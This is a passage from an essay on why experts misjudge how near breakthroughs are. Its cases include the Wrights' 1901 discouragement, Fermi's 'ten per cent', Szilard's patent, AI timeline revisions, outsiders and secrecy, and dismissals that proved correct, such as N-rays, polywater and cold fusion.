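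He was soon proved largely right about complexes. According to Proteopedia, the success rate rose from 31 per cent in 2020 to 90 per cent in 2022, mainly because other groups built a version of AlphaFold 2 for complexes into their own programs. Proteins with several shapes or no fixed shape are harder to score because no single structure is correct. In 2024 CASP had an interest group working on them, and it scheduled a talk on adapting AlphaFold to produce a range of shapes. Progress since AlphaFold 2 has disappointed some specialists. Five years after DeepMind published it, couteiral argued in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* that the expected run of further advances had never come.

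How proteins fold into their structures remains an open question. In 2022, *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* reported that nobody could accurately predict a folding pathway from scratch. *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era*, a May 2025 review, still treats the pathway as a separate question from the structure. *Many Ways Out* (June 2026) quotes the biophysicist George Rose and his colleagues, who compare AlphaFold's approach to skipping to the last scene of a film: "we know how it ends, but we do not know why."

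In 2012 Dill and MacCallum divided the protein folding problem into three questions: which forces determine the shape, how a chain folds so fast, and whether a computer can predict the result. AlphaFold 2 largely answered the third. A biologist who says the other two are still open is using a definition eight years older than the program to correct headlines that said DeepMind had solved "protein folding", rather than changing the standard after the fact. Someone who had called structure prediction hopeless and then claimed to have meant folding pathways would be changing the standard to defend the earlier dismissal. Few people could be doing this, because so few dismissals are on record.

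Another objection is that AlphaFold 2 does not explain anything. Chemistry World's *Protein structure prediction is a hard problem, but even harder ones remain* accepts that the success is real but says it brought no sudden leap in understanding why proteins fold as they do. Lupas and colleagues consider the demand for understanding a matter of semantics. They are right about CASP's main score, GDT, which measures only how closely a model matches the experimental structure. But biologists who wanted to know why proteins fold as they do never had grounds to treat that score as an answer.

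## Inventors who doubted their own success

AlQuraishi, who wrote protein-folding programs himself, expected AlphaFold 2's level of accuracy to arrive years later than it did. Wilbur Wright, Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard are odder cases because each doubted something he then helped achieve. Ord and Yudkowsky both cite Wright and Fermi, and Yudkowsky adds that people further from the work will be even more surprised. How much these cases prove depends on what the men said and how seriously they meant it.

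### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

On 5 November 1908, Wilbur Wright accepted a gold medal from the Aéro-Club de France in Paris. He told the club that in 1901 he had said to his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years, and that two years later the brothers had flown. He said the shock had made him avoid predictions ever since.

The summer of 1901 had gone badly. The brothers had nearly doubled the wing area of their glider, from 165 square feet to 308, so that it would carry a man like a kite in winds of 15 to 20 miles an hour. They calculated its lift from an older form of the lift equation, which *The Wright Story* gives as:

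L = k × S × V² × C

S, V and C are again the wing area, the speed and a number for the wing's shape and angle, while k fixes how hard a wind of a given speed pushes on a flat surface facing it. The brothers took C from tables that Otto Lilienthal had published. Edward Huffaker, who was building a glider for Chanute and camped with the Wrights that summer, compared the formula with a test in his diary for August 1901. He put the wind's pressure, kV², at 3.92 pounds per square foot and the area at 300 square feet:

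Predicted lift: 3.92 × 0.689 × 300 ≈ 810 pounds

Measured lift: 240 pounds

Huffaker also calculated that a flat surface should have lifted 244 pounds, so the curved wings seemed no better than flat ones. Because lift rises with the square of the wind speed, a glider with 30 per cent of the expected lift needs a wind about 1.8 times as fast at the same angle. A machine designed for a wind of 17 miles per hour would need one of 31 miles per hour.

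The usual value of k, 0.005 in pounds, feet and miles per hour, was much too high. Wilbur used the glider's performance to calculate a value of about 0.0033. This lowers the prediction from 810 pounds to about 535. Much of the remaining error probably came from applying Lilienthal's values of C to a wing of a different shape. The 1901 wings were 22 feet across and 7 feet deep, and a stubby wing lifts less per square foot than a long, narrow one.

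The glider also steered badly. On 22 August, the day he got home, Wilbur reported in a letter, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1901), that it did not always turn towards its lower wing. He said this "completely upsets our theories" of turning, and he thought it "very doubtful" that they would go back in October. The letter supports his memory of being discouraged, but it contains no forecast about flight. Neither does his diary entry for 27 July, where he wrote only that the glider was "less manageable than expected". The lack of a forecast is weak evidence that he didn't make one, because he told Chanute that September that the brothers' notes were brief and left out whatever they thought unimportant.

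Wilbur Wright's next actions are better evidence of his state of mind. By 29 August he was working through the glider's performance figures, and he had decided not to cut holes in its wings for an experiment because the brothers might need the glider again. On 2 September he agreed to address a society of engineers in Chicago, although according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission his sister had to persuade him. He told the engineers that the published tables seemed to contain serious errors. Orville, worried that he and Wilbur might have made the mistake themselves, mounted a curved surface and a flat one on a pivoted rod inside a small box and blew air past them.

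The tests confirmed the suspicion. Wilbur wrote to Chanute that a curved surface at 4.75 degrees to the wind balanced a flat one at 9.5 degrees, whereas the tables implied more than 24 degrees. He warned that the formula for flat surfaces applied only to squares, and his was a narrow rectangle. Some later results were so strange that the brothers doubted their instruments. As Wright and Wright describe, a square plate seemed to receive more pressure at 30 degrees than at 45, contrary to all earlier measurements. They checked this by fixing two plates to a weather vane, 80 degrees apart. If they were right, the vane could not stay pointing into the wind, because any small turn would increase the pressure on the plate at the smaller angle and turn the vane further. The vane swung away as they had calculated.

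Wilbur told the story of his prediction more than once. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes him recalling that he had said men would fly some day, "but that it would not be within our lifetime". He was 34 in 1901 and Orville turned 30 that August, so this roughly matches the fifty-year forecast. Orville later remembered Wilbur saying that man would not fly within a thousand years, and Time gives that figure as Wilbur's own prediction.

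Michael Aird's *Failures in technology forecasting?* suggests three reasons not to treat the remark as a failed forecast. Wilbur may have invented it to make his achievement sound more remarkable, his memory may have altered it, or he may have said it in a moment of frustration without believing it. One commenter replied that Aird had confirmed every fact he checked and offered only speculation against the usual reading.

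Passing frustration is the most likely of the three explanations, given the letters of 1901. Wilbur was plainly discouraged, but he would hardly have spent the following week calculating how to improve a glider if he had believed that flight was fifty years away. The remark is less likely to have been invented, because Orville remembered a similar one. The number was clearly misremembered in at least one version. Wilbur was also careless in the Paris speech. He told his audience that he had given up predicting, but in January of the same year he had written to Chanute that he still stood by his prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently.

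Even if he meant it, the remark was private and nobody is known to have written it down at the time, so it does not count as a dismissal in the sense used here. Chanute, by contrast, had written on 23 August that the brothers had performed "quite an achievement".

### Fermi's ten per cent

Fermi doubted whether uranium gives off neutrons when it splits. Szilard recalled that he had thought this very likely as soon as he heard of fission, and had wanted physicists to keep the matter secret from Germany. He asked Isidor Rabi, Fermi's colleague at Columbia, to tell Fermi so. A few days later Rabi reported that Fermi had said "Nuts!" Rabi did not know why, so he and Szilard went to Fermi's office and asked him.

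Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons, in which case a chain reaction could be made. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that this was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". He said that if he had pneumonia and his doctor gave him those odds of dying, he would get excited about it.

The exact words are less certain than their frequent quotation suggests, because Szilard told this story on tape around 1960, two decades later and after Fermi's death. His memory for dates was also poor. He said he heard about fission early in January 1939, but according to Anderson in *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard* (1974), Niels Bohr brought the news to America on a ship that arrived only on 16 January. The conversation probably took place around the end of the month, because Szilard recalled writing to Joliot-Curie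 in Paris afterwards, and that letter is dated 2 February.

Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked with Fermi at Columbia, remembered him as anything but dismissive. At a meeting in Washington on 26 January, Fermi himself suggested that fission might release neutrons, because the fragments would have too many of them. Anderson calls this only a guess, but it excited the audience so much that physicists rushed to telephone their laboratories. Fermi left before the meeting ended, and by 29 January Anderson's notebook listed the experiments Fermi wanted to do at once. Byers (2002), in *Fermi and Szilard*, credits Szilard with persuading Fermi to begin, but the dates in Anderson's notebook make that doubtful. A little later, Fermi urged Anderson to stay with him and work on ordinary uranium, and promised, "We'll be the first to make the chain reaction."

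Fermi may have said "Nuts!" to the request for secrecy rather than to the physics. Szilard thought they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, and Szilard took it to mean assuming one would happen and taking precautions. People can disagree about this even if they agree that the chance is ten per cent. Rabi offered no different estimate, so his objection was also about what to do.

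Ord contrasts the remark with the reactor that Fermi was running four years later. But as Szilard tells it, Fermi's estimate was mainly about whether fission releases neutrons. Fermi was about to test this himself, and the physics left room for doubt because the fragments could also get rid of their extra neutrons by slowly turning them into protons, which would release no neutrons to split other atoms. Szilard and Zinn detected the neutrons on 3 March, about five weeks after the conversation.

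### What one unlikely event can prove

Suppose an expert gives ten unrelated inventions a ten per cent chance each, and that these odds are exactly right. The chance that none of them arrives is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so the chance that at least one does is about 65 per cent. An expert with perfect calibration will therefore more often than not leave behind at least one success that he called unlikely, and anyone can quote it against him later.

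A single result tells us a little about calibration. If Fermi said ten per cent about things that actually happen half the time, the discovery of neutrons was five times as likely as it would be if he was well calibrated, so it should multiply the odds that he was too pessimistic in this way by five. However, this holds only if someone chose the forecast before knowing how it turned out, and people repeat this one because it turned out badly. To judge Fermi's calibration, we would need many of his other estimates, including those for things that never happened.

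Aird concludes that Fermi may have been well calibrated but unlucky, and that the failure was mostly one of communication, since most people would take "remote" to mean far less than ten per cent. Commenters disagreed. One said that learning the number changed their view of the incident. Another answered that a badly worded forecast misleads people as much as a wrong one. If experts who privately believe in a ten per cent chance always call it remote, listeners can't tell whether a technology is close. Aird replied that people can ask for a number, as Rabi did, although experts often have reasons not to give one.

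The second commenter also called the ten per cent a red herring, arguing that because Fermi thought a chain reaction was probably impossible, he lacked most of the information he needed, and would have lacked just as much if he had said 0.001 per cent. The commenter is right about how hard the forecast was, but the number matters a great deal to anyone who has to act on it. A ten per cent chance of a new kind of bomb justifies expensive precautions that may not be justified at one in 100,000.

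### Szilard's withdrawn patent

Szilard's doubt is the best documented of the three, because he put it in a letter at the time. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the chain reaction, since he could not make the process work. Anderson dates Hahn and Strassmann's discovery of fission to the next day. Szilard cancelled the withdrawal by telegram on 26 January 1939 and confirmed this by letter a week later. He remembered hearing about fission before his first letter reached the Admiralty, but if Bohr brought the news in mid-January, the letter had probably been in London for some time by then.

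Unlike Wilbur and Fermi, Szilard stopped his search. Two weeks of experiments at Rochester had explained indium's puzzling radioactivity without any splitting, and he had no other promising element. But he had never carried out the survey of all 92 elements that he had once tried to pay for. His letter was a fair report on his own search, but it was little evidence about the elements he had not tested.

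Szilard could not have known that two chemists in Berlin, who were not looking for a chain reaction, were about to discover the fact he was missing. But after five years of work he knew what he needed, so he understood the importance of fission as soon as Wigner described it. Wilbur Wright was in a similar position in 1901. He could see that the calculations were wrong, but until he had made his own measurements he could not tell whether correcting them would take months or decades.

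### Pioneers who expected too much

Inventors have also been overconfident, sometimes about the same problem. In 1897, after his steam-driven models had flown, Samuel Langley wrote in *McClure's* that the "great universal highway overhead" would soon open. He was right about flight, which came six years later, but he was wrong to think that his models had settled the main question, and his full-sized machine failed twice.

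Szilard was wrong to put his faith in beryllium. He told Patrick Blackett that they ought to get a mass of it large enough to show whether it could sustain a chain reaction, at a time when the metal was almost unobtainable. Nobody paid for the experiment, which would have been expensive and would have produced no chain reaction, because beryllium is stable.

Fermi went from too little confidence to too much within a few months. In the spring of 1939 he, Szilard and Anderson tested uranium in water and found that the uranium gave off more neutrons than it absorbed. Szilard recalled that they believed such a system would sustain a chain reaction until George Placzek, a visiting physicist, explained that reducing the water so that it absorbed fewer neutrons would only make the uranium absorb more without splitting. Placzek suggested replacing the water with helium. Fermi found this funny, but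 Szilard took the criticism seriously and turned to graphite. According to Anderson, Szilard convinced himself that graphite would work before he had hard evidence, because he thought it too risky to assume anything else. Graphite did work, but Szilard's confidence should not count as a forecast, because he was choosing a safe assumption for wartime.

The French pioneers of flight were too hopeful as well. Around the start of 1906, Ernest Archdeacon, Alberto Santos-Dumont and Ferdinand Ferber predicted that France would surpass the Wrights within three months. Wilbur pointed out two years later that it still had not. His own forecast of at least five years also looked wrong after Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel in July 1909. Wilbur could have replied that Blériot's solution was not independent, because the French had by then learned much from the Wrights.

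### AI researchers who shortened their estimates

Geoffrey Hinton helped develop the methods for training neural networks that current AI systems depend on. In March 2023 he told CBS that until quite recently he had thought general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away, and that he now thought it might be 20 years or less. In early May he told *The New York Times* that he had expected AI to become smarter than people in "30 to 50 years or even longer". Two days later he wrote on Twitter that he now predicted 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence".

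The old estimate that Hinton recalled therefore grew longer in about five weeks, somewhat as Wilbur's remark grew in the retelling, though the difference may be because the two questions were not quite the same. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, revised his own estimate in a similar way. He told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but that it might come within two decades and possibly within a few years.

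These statements are better evidence of a real change of mind than the Paris speech, because both men gave their new estimates publicly as soon as they changed them. They were also responding to something they had seen. Hinton explained that chatbots had led him to think digital networks might learn better than brains, partly because many copies of a network can share what each one learns. Other people can examine this argument, whereas the "fifty years" remark on the way home from Kitty Hawk came without one.

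The revision shows that Hinton had come to think his earlier estimate was too long, but it can't show that the new one is right, since his range runs from 2028 to 2043. He has also been too optimistic despite his expertise. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but ten years later hospitals are still training them.

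## Why experts miss what is close

Geoffrey Hinton understood neural networks as well as anyone when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. But his forecast also depended on how hospitals work, which was not his subject. Simon Newcomb was even further from his field when he wrote about flight, because he had spent his career calculating the motions of the moon and planets. But Samuel Langley was also an astronomer, and his steam-driven models flew in 1896. Octave Chanute, who expected a powered flight within a year or so, had built railways and bridges. Langley and Chanute differed from Newcomb more in their years of experiments than in their training.

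Lack of expertise in the subject explains only one of the four standard cases. In the other three, Rutherford led his field, Coulom had invented the search method that the strongest Go programs used, and Mohammed AlQuraishi had entered his own program in the protein contest whose next results he underestimated.

People usually offer other explanations. Outsiders may have made the breakthrough while the experts were watching each other, or the inventors may have kept their work secret or used a method the critic did not know. The table shows whether each explanation fits what the critic could have known when he spoke. Protein structure prediction has no clear dismissal, so that row uses AlQuraishi's cautious forecast of December 2018.

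| Case | Did outsiders do it? | Was it secret? | Did it use a method the critic did not know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | Partly. The Wrights had no scientific training, but had made about a thousand glides in 1902 | No. They had not yet flown when Newcomb wrote | Partly. Newcomb considered an engine-driven wing, but not a deep braced frame or a pilot who balances the machine |
| Chain reaction | Partly. Szilard was new to nuclear physics, but Hahn and Fermi were leaders in their fields | No. There was nothing to hide when Rutherford spoke | Yes. Nobody knew of fission |
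| Computer Go | No. Two of AlphaGo's main authors had worked on Go programs for years | No. AlphaGo did not exist when Coulom spoke | Yes. Neural networks chose and scored the moves |
| Protein structure | Partly. DeepMind was a newcomer, but a leading specialist had advised it | Partly. All the groups hid their work between contests | Partly. AlQuraishi knew many of the ingredients, but not how well they would work together |

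### Outsiders

Specialists in flight were watching the wrong people. The University of Houston's *Ahead of its Time* describes a journal called *Flying*, which first appeared in January 1901. Its first picture was of Langley, and it kept mentioning him and the airship pilot Alberto Santos-Dumont. In 1903 it illustrated an article on the new Paris airships with an 1843 design for wings that a man would flap by turning cranks. But readers who expected Langley to win were wrong only about who would fly first. Newcomb thought nobody would, so overlooking the Wright brothers doesn't explain his mistake.

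Leo Szilard recalled that he had not worked in nuclear physics before 1933 and was strongly tempted to move into biology. The physiologist A. V. Hill offered to find him a teaching post and suggested that he read up each demonstration the day before he gave it. Szilard had the idea of the chain reaction as a newcomer, but experienced radiochemists found a suitable element after he had searched for one for five years without success.

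AlphaGo is a poor example of a breakthrough by outsiders. David Silver, one of its main authors, had written his doctoral thesis on computer Go, and Coulom had helped supervise the thesis of another, Aja Huang. Coulom forecast too long a wait partly because he underestimated what people he knew would do next.

Four cases are too few to say whether outsiders have an advantage. InnoCentive, which posts scientific problems online for firms whose own laboratories have mostly failed to solve them, provides a larger sample. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 of these problems from 26 firms. Anyone could register, and membership grew to about 80,000. On average, 241 people read the full description of a problem and ten submitted solutions, which the firm's scientists judged without knowing who had written them. The typical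 prize was $25,000. The firms accepted solutions to 49 problems, or 29.5 per cent.

Jeppesen and Lakhani then asked people who had sent in solutions to rate how far the problem lay from their own field, from 1 for inside it to 7 for outside it. They received 320 complete answers, 39 of them from winners. Each step away from the solver's own field raised the odds of winning by 3.3 per cent. The evidence for this is weak, because with people who had worked in teams left out, chance would produce an effect of that size about one time in nine. Women, whom Jeppesen and Lakhani treat as outsiders because the scientific establishment has often excluded them, did better than men. Seven of the 32 women had won, compared with 32 of the 288 men, but seven winners are too few to support a theory.

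These outsiders were generally well trained, and about 65 per cent of those who answered had doctorates. Nearly three-quarters of the winners had adapted solutions that they or others had already developed, although the losers did this about as often. Solvers who listed fewer scientific interests did slightly better. Successful outsiders therefore seem to be specialists from other fields who already know of a solution they can adapt.

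The study is better evidence about who solves problems than about forecasting. The firms' own scientists had already failed to solve most of the problems, so the sample leaves out the ones that insiders solved easily. Nobody asked those scientists whether they thought a solution was possible, and a firm that offers $25,000 for a solution presumably thinks one is possible. Outsiders also failed to solve seven in ten of the posted problems, so a prediction that a given problem would go unsolved would usually have been right.

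Jeppesen and Lakhani also describe an older case that does include a dismissal. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, the main scientific adviser to the board that judged the entries, held that only astronomy could provide one. John Harrison, a Yorkshire carpenter and clockmaker, eventually solved the problem with a clock, using his expertise in clockmaking though he was an outsider to astronomy.

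### Leading scientists and resistance to new ideas

Outsiders may also stay away from a field because of the people who lead it. Max Planck, the physicist who founded quantum theory, wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this claim using the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. They identified 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked and compared them with similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive.

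After a scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted, and everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Five years later, the extra papers had fully offset the decline. Most of them were by newcomers to the subfield, and most did not cite the dead scientist. The increase was largest among papers that later became very highly cited.

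Few of these eminent scientists could have been deliberately keeping rivals out. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist in the scientist's own subfield. The newcomers brought new ideas but did not overturn the subfield's prevailing beliefs. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results outside the life sciences, and note that earlier studies found little evidence for Planck's claim for revolutionary ideas.

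The study counts papers and grants and does not measure how good anyone's predictions were. At most, it suggests that a leading scientist may see too few of the possible approaches, because people who would try others have gone elsewhere. This does not seem to fit Rutherford, who died in October 1937, fourteen months before the discovery of fission. Hahn and Strassmann were following up experiments that Fermi had published in 1934, and Rutherford had written to Fermi to congratulate him on them.

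The sociologist Bernard Barber argued more broadly in *Science* in 1961 that scientists themselves resist discoveries, and that scholars had studied this much less than resistance from religion and ideology. He attributed it to causes including the theories scientists already hold, their views about proper methods, and the professional standing of whoever makes the claim. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg wrote in *resistance to scientific discovery* (2004) that his own interest in the subject went back at least to Barber's article, and that other papers had cited it 173 times.

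Barber was writing about resistance to discoveries that had already been made. His account fits Robert Oppenheimer, who argued for a few hours that fission was impossible. It fits Rutherford's 1933 speech less well, because Rutherford had no discovery to resist. But existing theories can also limit what scientists expect, as they did before the discovery of fission.

### Disbelief after 1903

The Wrights met plenty of the kind of resistance Barber describes, and people usually excused it by saying the brothers had been secretive. Fred Kelly argues in *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown* that they hid very little. He was their authorised biographer and plainly on their side, but he also interviewed the editors who had ignored them.

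In the spring of 1904, the Wright brothers began using an 87-acre cow pasture eight miles from Dayton. A tram line and a public road ran along one side and a railway along another. Before their first trial there, they wrote to all the newspapers in Dayton and Cincinnati, and at least a dozen reporters came. The engine ran badly and the wind was too light, so the airplane rose only five or six feet and came down after about sixty feet. One or two reporters returned the next day, when the engine was still running badly, and none came again.

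By September 1904 the Wright brothers were flying in circles. Dan Kumler, the city editor of the *Dayton Daily News*, recalled that people who had seen them from the tram kept coming in to ask why the paper had not mentioned the flights. "We just didn't believe it," he told Kelly. He added that the Wrights had been terribly secretive. When Kelly asked how they could have been secretive over an open field, Kumler admitted that he and his colleagues had been "just plain dumb". Luther Beard, who ran another Dayton paper, often rode the tram with the brothers and felt sorry for them. He once asked Orville whether they really stayed up for five minutes. Orville said that they often did, and Beard concluded that it could not be news.

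Amos Root, who sold beekeeping supplies, took more interest. He watched the Wrights fly their first full circle and wrote about them in his magazine, *Gleanings in Bee Culture*. He also sent the editor of *Scientific American* an eyewitness account and permission to use it, but the editor did not follow it up. In December 1905, more than two months after the 24-mile flight, the magazine still credited the Wrights with only about half a mile. The next month it published its sceptical article, which asked why no reporter had noticed the longer flights. Reporters had been invited to the field, and Root had written to the magazine.

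Kelly overstates his case in places. He concedes that the brothers at first tried not to be in the air when a tram passed, and that they asked one visitor not to take photographs. They also stopped flying between the autumn of 1905 and the spring of 1908, while they negotiated with possible buyers, so doubters could not go and watch them fly for more than two years. Kelly mocks *Scientific American* for printing an October 1906 letter arguing that man might fly within a few years, but he leaves out the magazine's article from that April, which had accepted the flights as real.

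Anyone who made an effort could quickly find out that the Wright brothers had flown. In December 1905 Henry Weaver, an Ohio businessman, went to Dayton for his brother-in-law, a member of the Aéro-Club de France. Orville introduced him to a banker's family and some neighbouring farmers who had seen the flights, and Weaver went home convinced. Most of the club's members did not believe his report. Several Frenchmen were trying to build flying machines, and the club hoped that one of them would be first.

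The US Army also dismissed the Wrights. In October 1905 its ordnance board told them that it did not pay for experiments, although they had not asked for money. It later said that it would do nothing until someone produced a machine that could fly horizontally and carry an operator. The Wrights had built one almost two years earlier. Widespread disbelief ended only in September 1908, when Orville flew for the Army at Fort Myer, near Washington. President Roosevelt's son remembered the crowd's gasp as one of complete surprise.

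The Wrights' secrecy was thus a minor cause of the disbelief, and it cannot excuse Newcomb's article of October 1903, which appeared before they had made a powered flight. Experts who accepted the facts did not always make better forecasts. Alexander Graham Bell was one of the first scientists to believe that the Wrights had flown, but in 1907 he said that their reported speed of 34 miles an hour was so dangerous that aeroplanes would always be impractical.

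### Secrecy from 1939 to 1945

Physicists who worked on fission hid their results. Szilard's first attempt to arrange this failed in the spring of 1939, when Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published evidence that fission releases neutrons. Fermi also opposed secrecy, but according to Byers, Szilard prevailed and the physicists postponed publishing their uranium results until after the war.

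One of the results they withheld, in 1940, was a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs very few neutrons. Early the next year, Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured graphite for the German uranium project and found much higher absorption, probably because of impurities. The Germans relied on heavy water instead, which was extremely scarce. If they had seen the American figure, they might have judged the prospects of a graphite reactor very differently.

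Insiders then came to know far more than the public. Fermi's reactor ran in December 1942, but the public learned about the atomic project only after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. Harry Truman did not know about the project while he was vice-president. In June 1945, a committee of project scientists in Chicago, chaired by James Franck, described its members as a small group of citizens "cognizant of a grave danger" of which the rest of mankind was unaware.

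Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German project, was in British custody at a country house when he heard about the bombing of Hiroshima. Hidden microphones recorded him doubting that the bomb had anything to do with uranium. Secrecy explains much of his doubt, but he had also greatly overestimated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need.

However, people who knew the secret did not always expect success. Szilard told the physicists Patrick Blackett and G. P. Thomson about the chain reaction years before anyone withheld a paper on fission, and neither showed any enthusiasm. Fermi had access to the best uranium data in the world, but Byers writes that for about the first two years of his work, Fermi did not believe anyone could build a bomb. When the physicist Mark Oliphant visited him in the spring of 1941, Fermi was interested only in whether a reactor would work.

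### Unreleased AI systems

DeepMind kept AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui private for nearly four months, until *Nature* published the paper. But this secrecy does little to excuse the longer forecasts about Go. If Coulom had heard about the win the day it happened, he would have learned a few months sooner that he was wrong, but his original forecast would have been no more accurate.

AI companies routinely have models that the public has not seen, because they test and adjust a model between training and release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Anyone who used ChatGPT in February 2023 to judge what the best language models could not do was therefore testing a weaker model than the one OpenAI already had. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and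 that the company did not plan to release a model with such mathematical ability for several months. Forecasters who followed the news could take that result into account, even though they could not try the model.

A seven-month delay can easily make a statement about what AI cannot do today wrong, but it makes little difference to a forecast that something is twenty years away. The delay could also grow. Competition gives companies a reason to release models quickly, but a company can keep a model for longer if it judges the model too dangerous to sell or more valuable for its own research. People outside the companies cannot measure the current delay directly, so they can only make claims about the systems they have been able to test and say when they tested them.

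### The limits of a known method

Critics' unfamiliarity with the method behind a breakthrough fits more of the cases than secrecy or the involvement of outsiders does. The reasons for that unfamiliarity varied. Rutherford could not have known about fission, but parts of the methods that produced results sooner than Coulom and AlQuraishi expected were already in use when the two made their forecasts.

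This explanation can easily become empty. Almost every breakthrough involves something new, so one can always say afterwards that the critic did not know about it. The explanation has to be able to fail, and it partly fails for Newcomb, whose main mistake was misjudging a method he had already considered.

This explanation is still the most useful one for judging new dismissals, because a reader can check whether the reasons for a dismissal apply to the goal itself or only to one way of reaching it. Rutherford's arithmetic and Coulom's estimate each depended on one method, and readers could have noticed this at the time even if they couldn't guess what would replace it. By contrast, outsiders are always working on hard problems and usually fail, so their presence is weak evidence that a breakthrough is near. Secrecy matters mostly for claims about the present and the next year or so.

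The check cannot show that a replacement exists. No known law ruled out the new natural forces that Newcomb hoped would carry people between continents, but nobody has found them. A method that already works on a similar problem and is improving quickly is a better sign, and Go had one by 2014. Atomic energy had nothing comparable in 1933. The best forecast a physicist could have made then was probably conditional, like Lev Landau's a year later, which named the missing discovery.

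## Dismissals that proved correct

In his September 1901 *McClure's* article, Newcomb correctly dismissed rainmaking and airships, though he also wrongly dismissed flying machines.

Ten years earlier, Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to test whether explosions would bring rain. Robert Dyrenforth, a patent lawyer, led the party, which exploded dynamite on the ground and gas-filled balloons overhead. He reported success, but the expedition's meteorologist did not. Newcomb remarked that nobody would expect to raise the tide in New York Harbor by blowing up the water. Rain over dry land needs a current of moist air from elsewhere, and he thought bringing one in was the same kind of problem as changing the Gulf Stream.

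A rough calculation supports Newcomb. An inch of rain on one square mile is about 66,000 tonnes of water, and condensing that much vapour releases as much heat as 39,000 tons of TNT. The rain continues only if the air keeps cooling despite this heat, which it does by rising. Dynamite adds a little more heat and no moisture. In 1946 Vincent Schaefer did make snow fall from a cloud by dropping dry ice into it from an aeroplane. His method works only on clouds that already hold very cold droplets, so Newcomb was still right that the moisture has to be there.

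Newcomb thought a steerable balloon might be possible, but not as a vehicle for ordinary passengers and freight, because it would need a thousand times the bulk of a train carrying the same weight. Zeppelins took paying passengers across the Atlantic in the 1930s, but airships never became ordinary transport. Newcomb had found a real limit, because a balloon can lift no more than the weight of the air it displaces, about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, whatever gas or frame the builder chooses.

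Newcomb was forecasting what inventors would achieve. Most of the famous correct dismissals are instead verdicts on results that someone had already announced.

### N-rays and polywater

In spring 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist in Nancy, France, announced a new kind of radiation, which he named N-rays after the town. They were supposed to pass through wood and metal and slightly brighten a small spark or a faintly glowing screen. Observers judged the brightness by eye in a dark room. Dozens of French scientists saw the effect, and some reported N-rays coming from human nerves and muscles, but leading physicists in Britain and Germany could not see it.

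Robert Wood, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, visited Blondlot's laboratory in September 1904. He asked the observers to say when he put his hand in the path of the rays, and they never got it right. Blondlot also used an aluminium prism to spread the rays into bands, whose positions he read to a tenth of a millimetre, although the beam was two or three millimetres wide. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, and the readings stayed the same. *Nature* published his letter on 29 September, about eighteen months after the first announcement. Physicists outside France lost interest almost at once, though a few of Blondlot's supporters carried on for another year or two.

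The dispute over polywater took much longer to settle. In 1962 Nikolai Fedyakin, a Soviet chemist, described an odd liquid that formed when water vapour condensed in hair-thin glass or quartz tubes. Boris Deryagin's laboratory in Moscow found it denser and far more viscous than water, with a much lower freezing point. In 1969 American chemists published an infrared spectrum unlike ordinary water's and proposed that the molecules had joined into a polymer. Many laboratories then made the substance, and one scientist warned in *Nature* that it might spread and solidify the oceans.

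Each tube yielded so little liquid that a trace of dirt could change its properties. Denis Rousseau and Sergio Porto of Bell Laboratories analysed samples and found them full of sodium and other impurities. Rousseau then tested sweat he had collected after a game of handball, and its infrared spectrum closely resembled that of polywater. Deryagin conceded in 1973 that impurities explained the strange properties, eleven years after Fedyakin's report and four years after polywater's infrared spectrum made it famous.

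The physicist Richard Feynman is said to have rejected polywater without doing an experiment. He argued that if water had a more stable form, some animal would have evolved to drink water, excrete polywater and live on the energy released. He was right, but Otto Frisch's similar argument about uranium deposits had been wrong. Rousseau's analysis was much better evidence against polywater because it identified what was in the tubes.

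### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a jar. They had passed a current between palladium and platinum electrodes in heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium packed into the palladium, and the cell seemed to give off more heat than the current supplied. They thought the extra heat was too great to come from any chemical reaction.

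When two deuterium nuclei (D) fuse, they nearly always do so in one of two ways, which are about equally common:

D + D → helium-3 + neutron + 3.3 MeV

D + D → tritium + proton + 4.0 MeV

One watt is about 6.2 × 10¹² MeV per second, so each watt of heat requires

6.2 × 10¹² ÷ 3.65 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹² fusions per second

and half of them should release a neutron. Anyone who stood a metre from an unshielded one-watt cell would have received a fatal dose within about an hour. Fleischmann and Pons reported tens of thousands of neutrons per second, less than a ten-millionth of the number needed. Even these were doubtful. They had inferred them from gamma rays, and physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that the published gamma-ray peak had the wrong shape.

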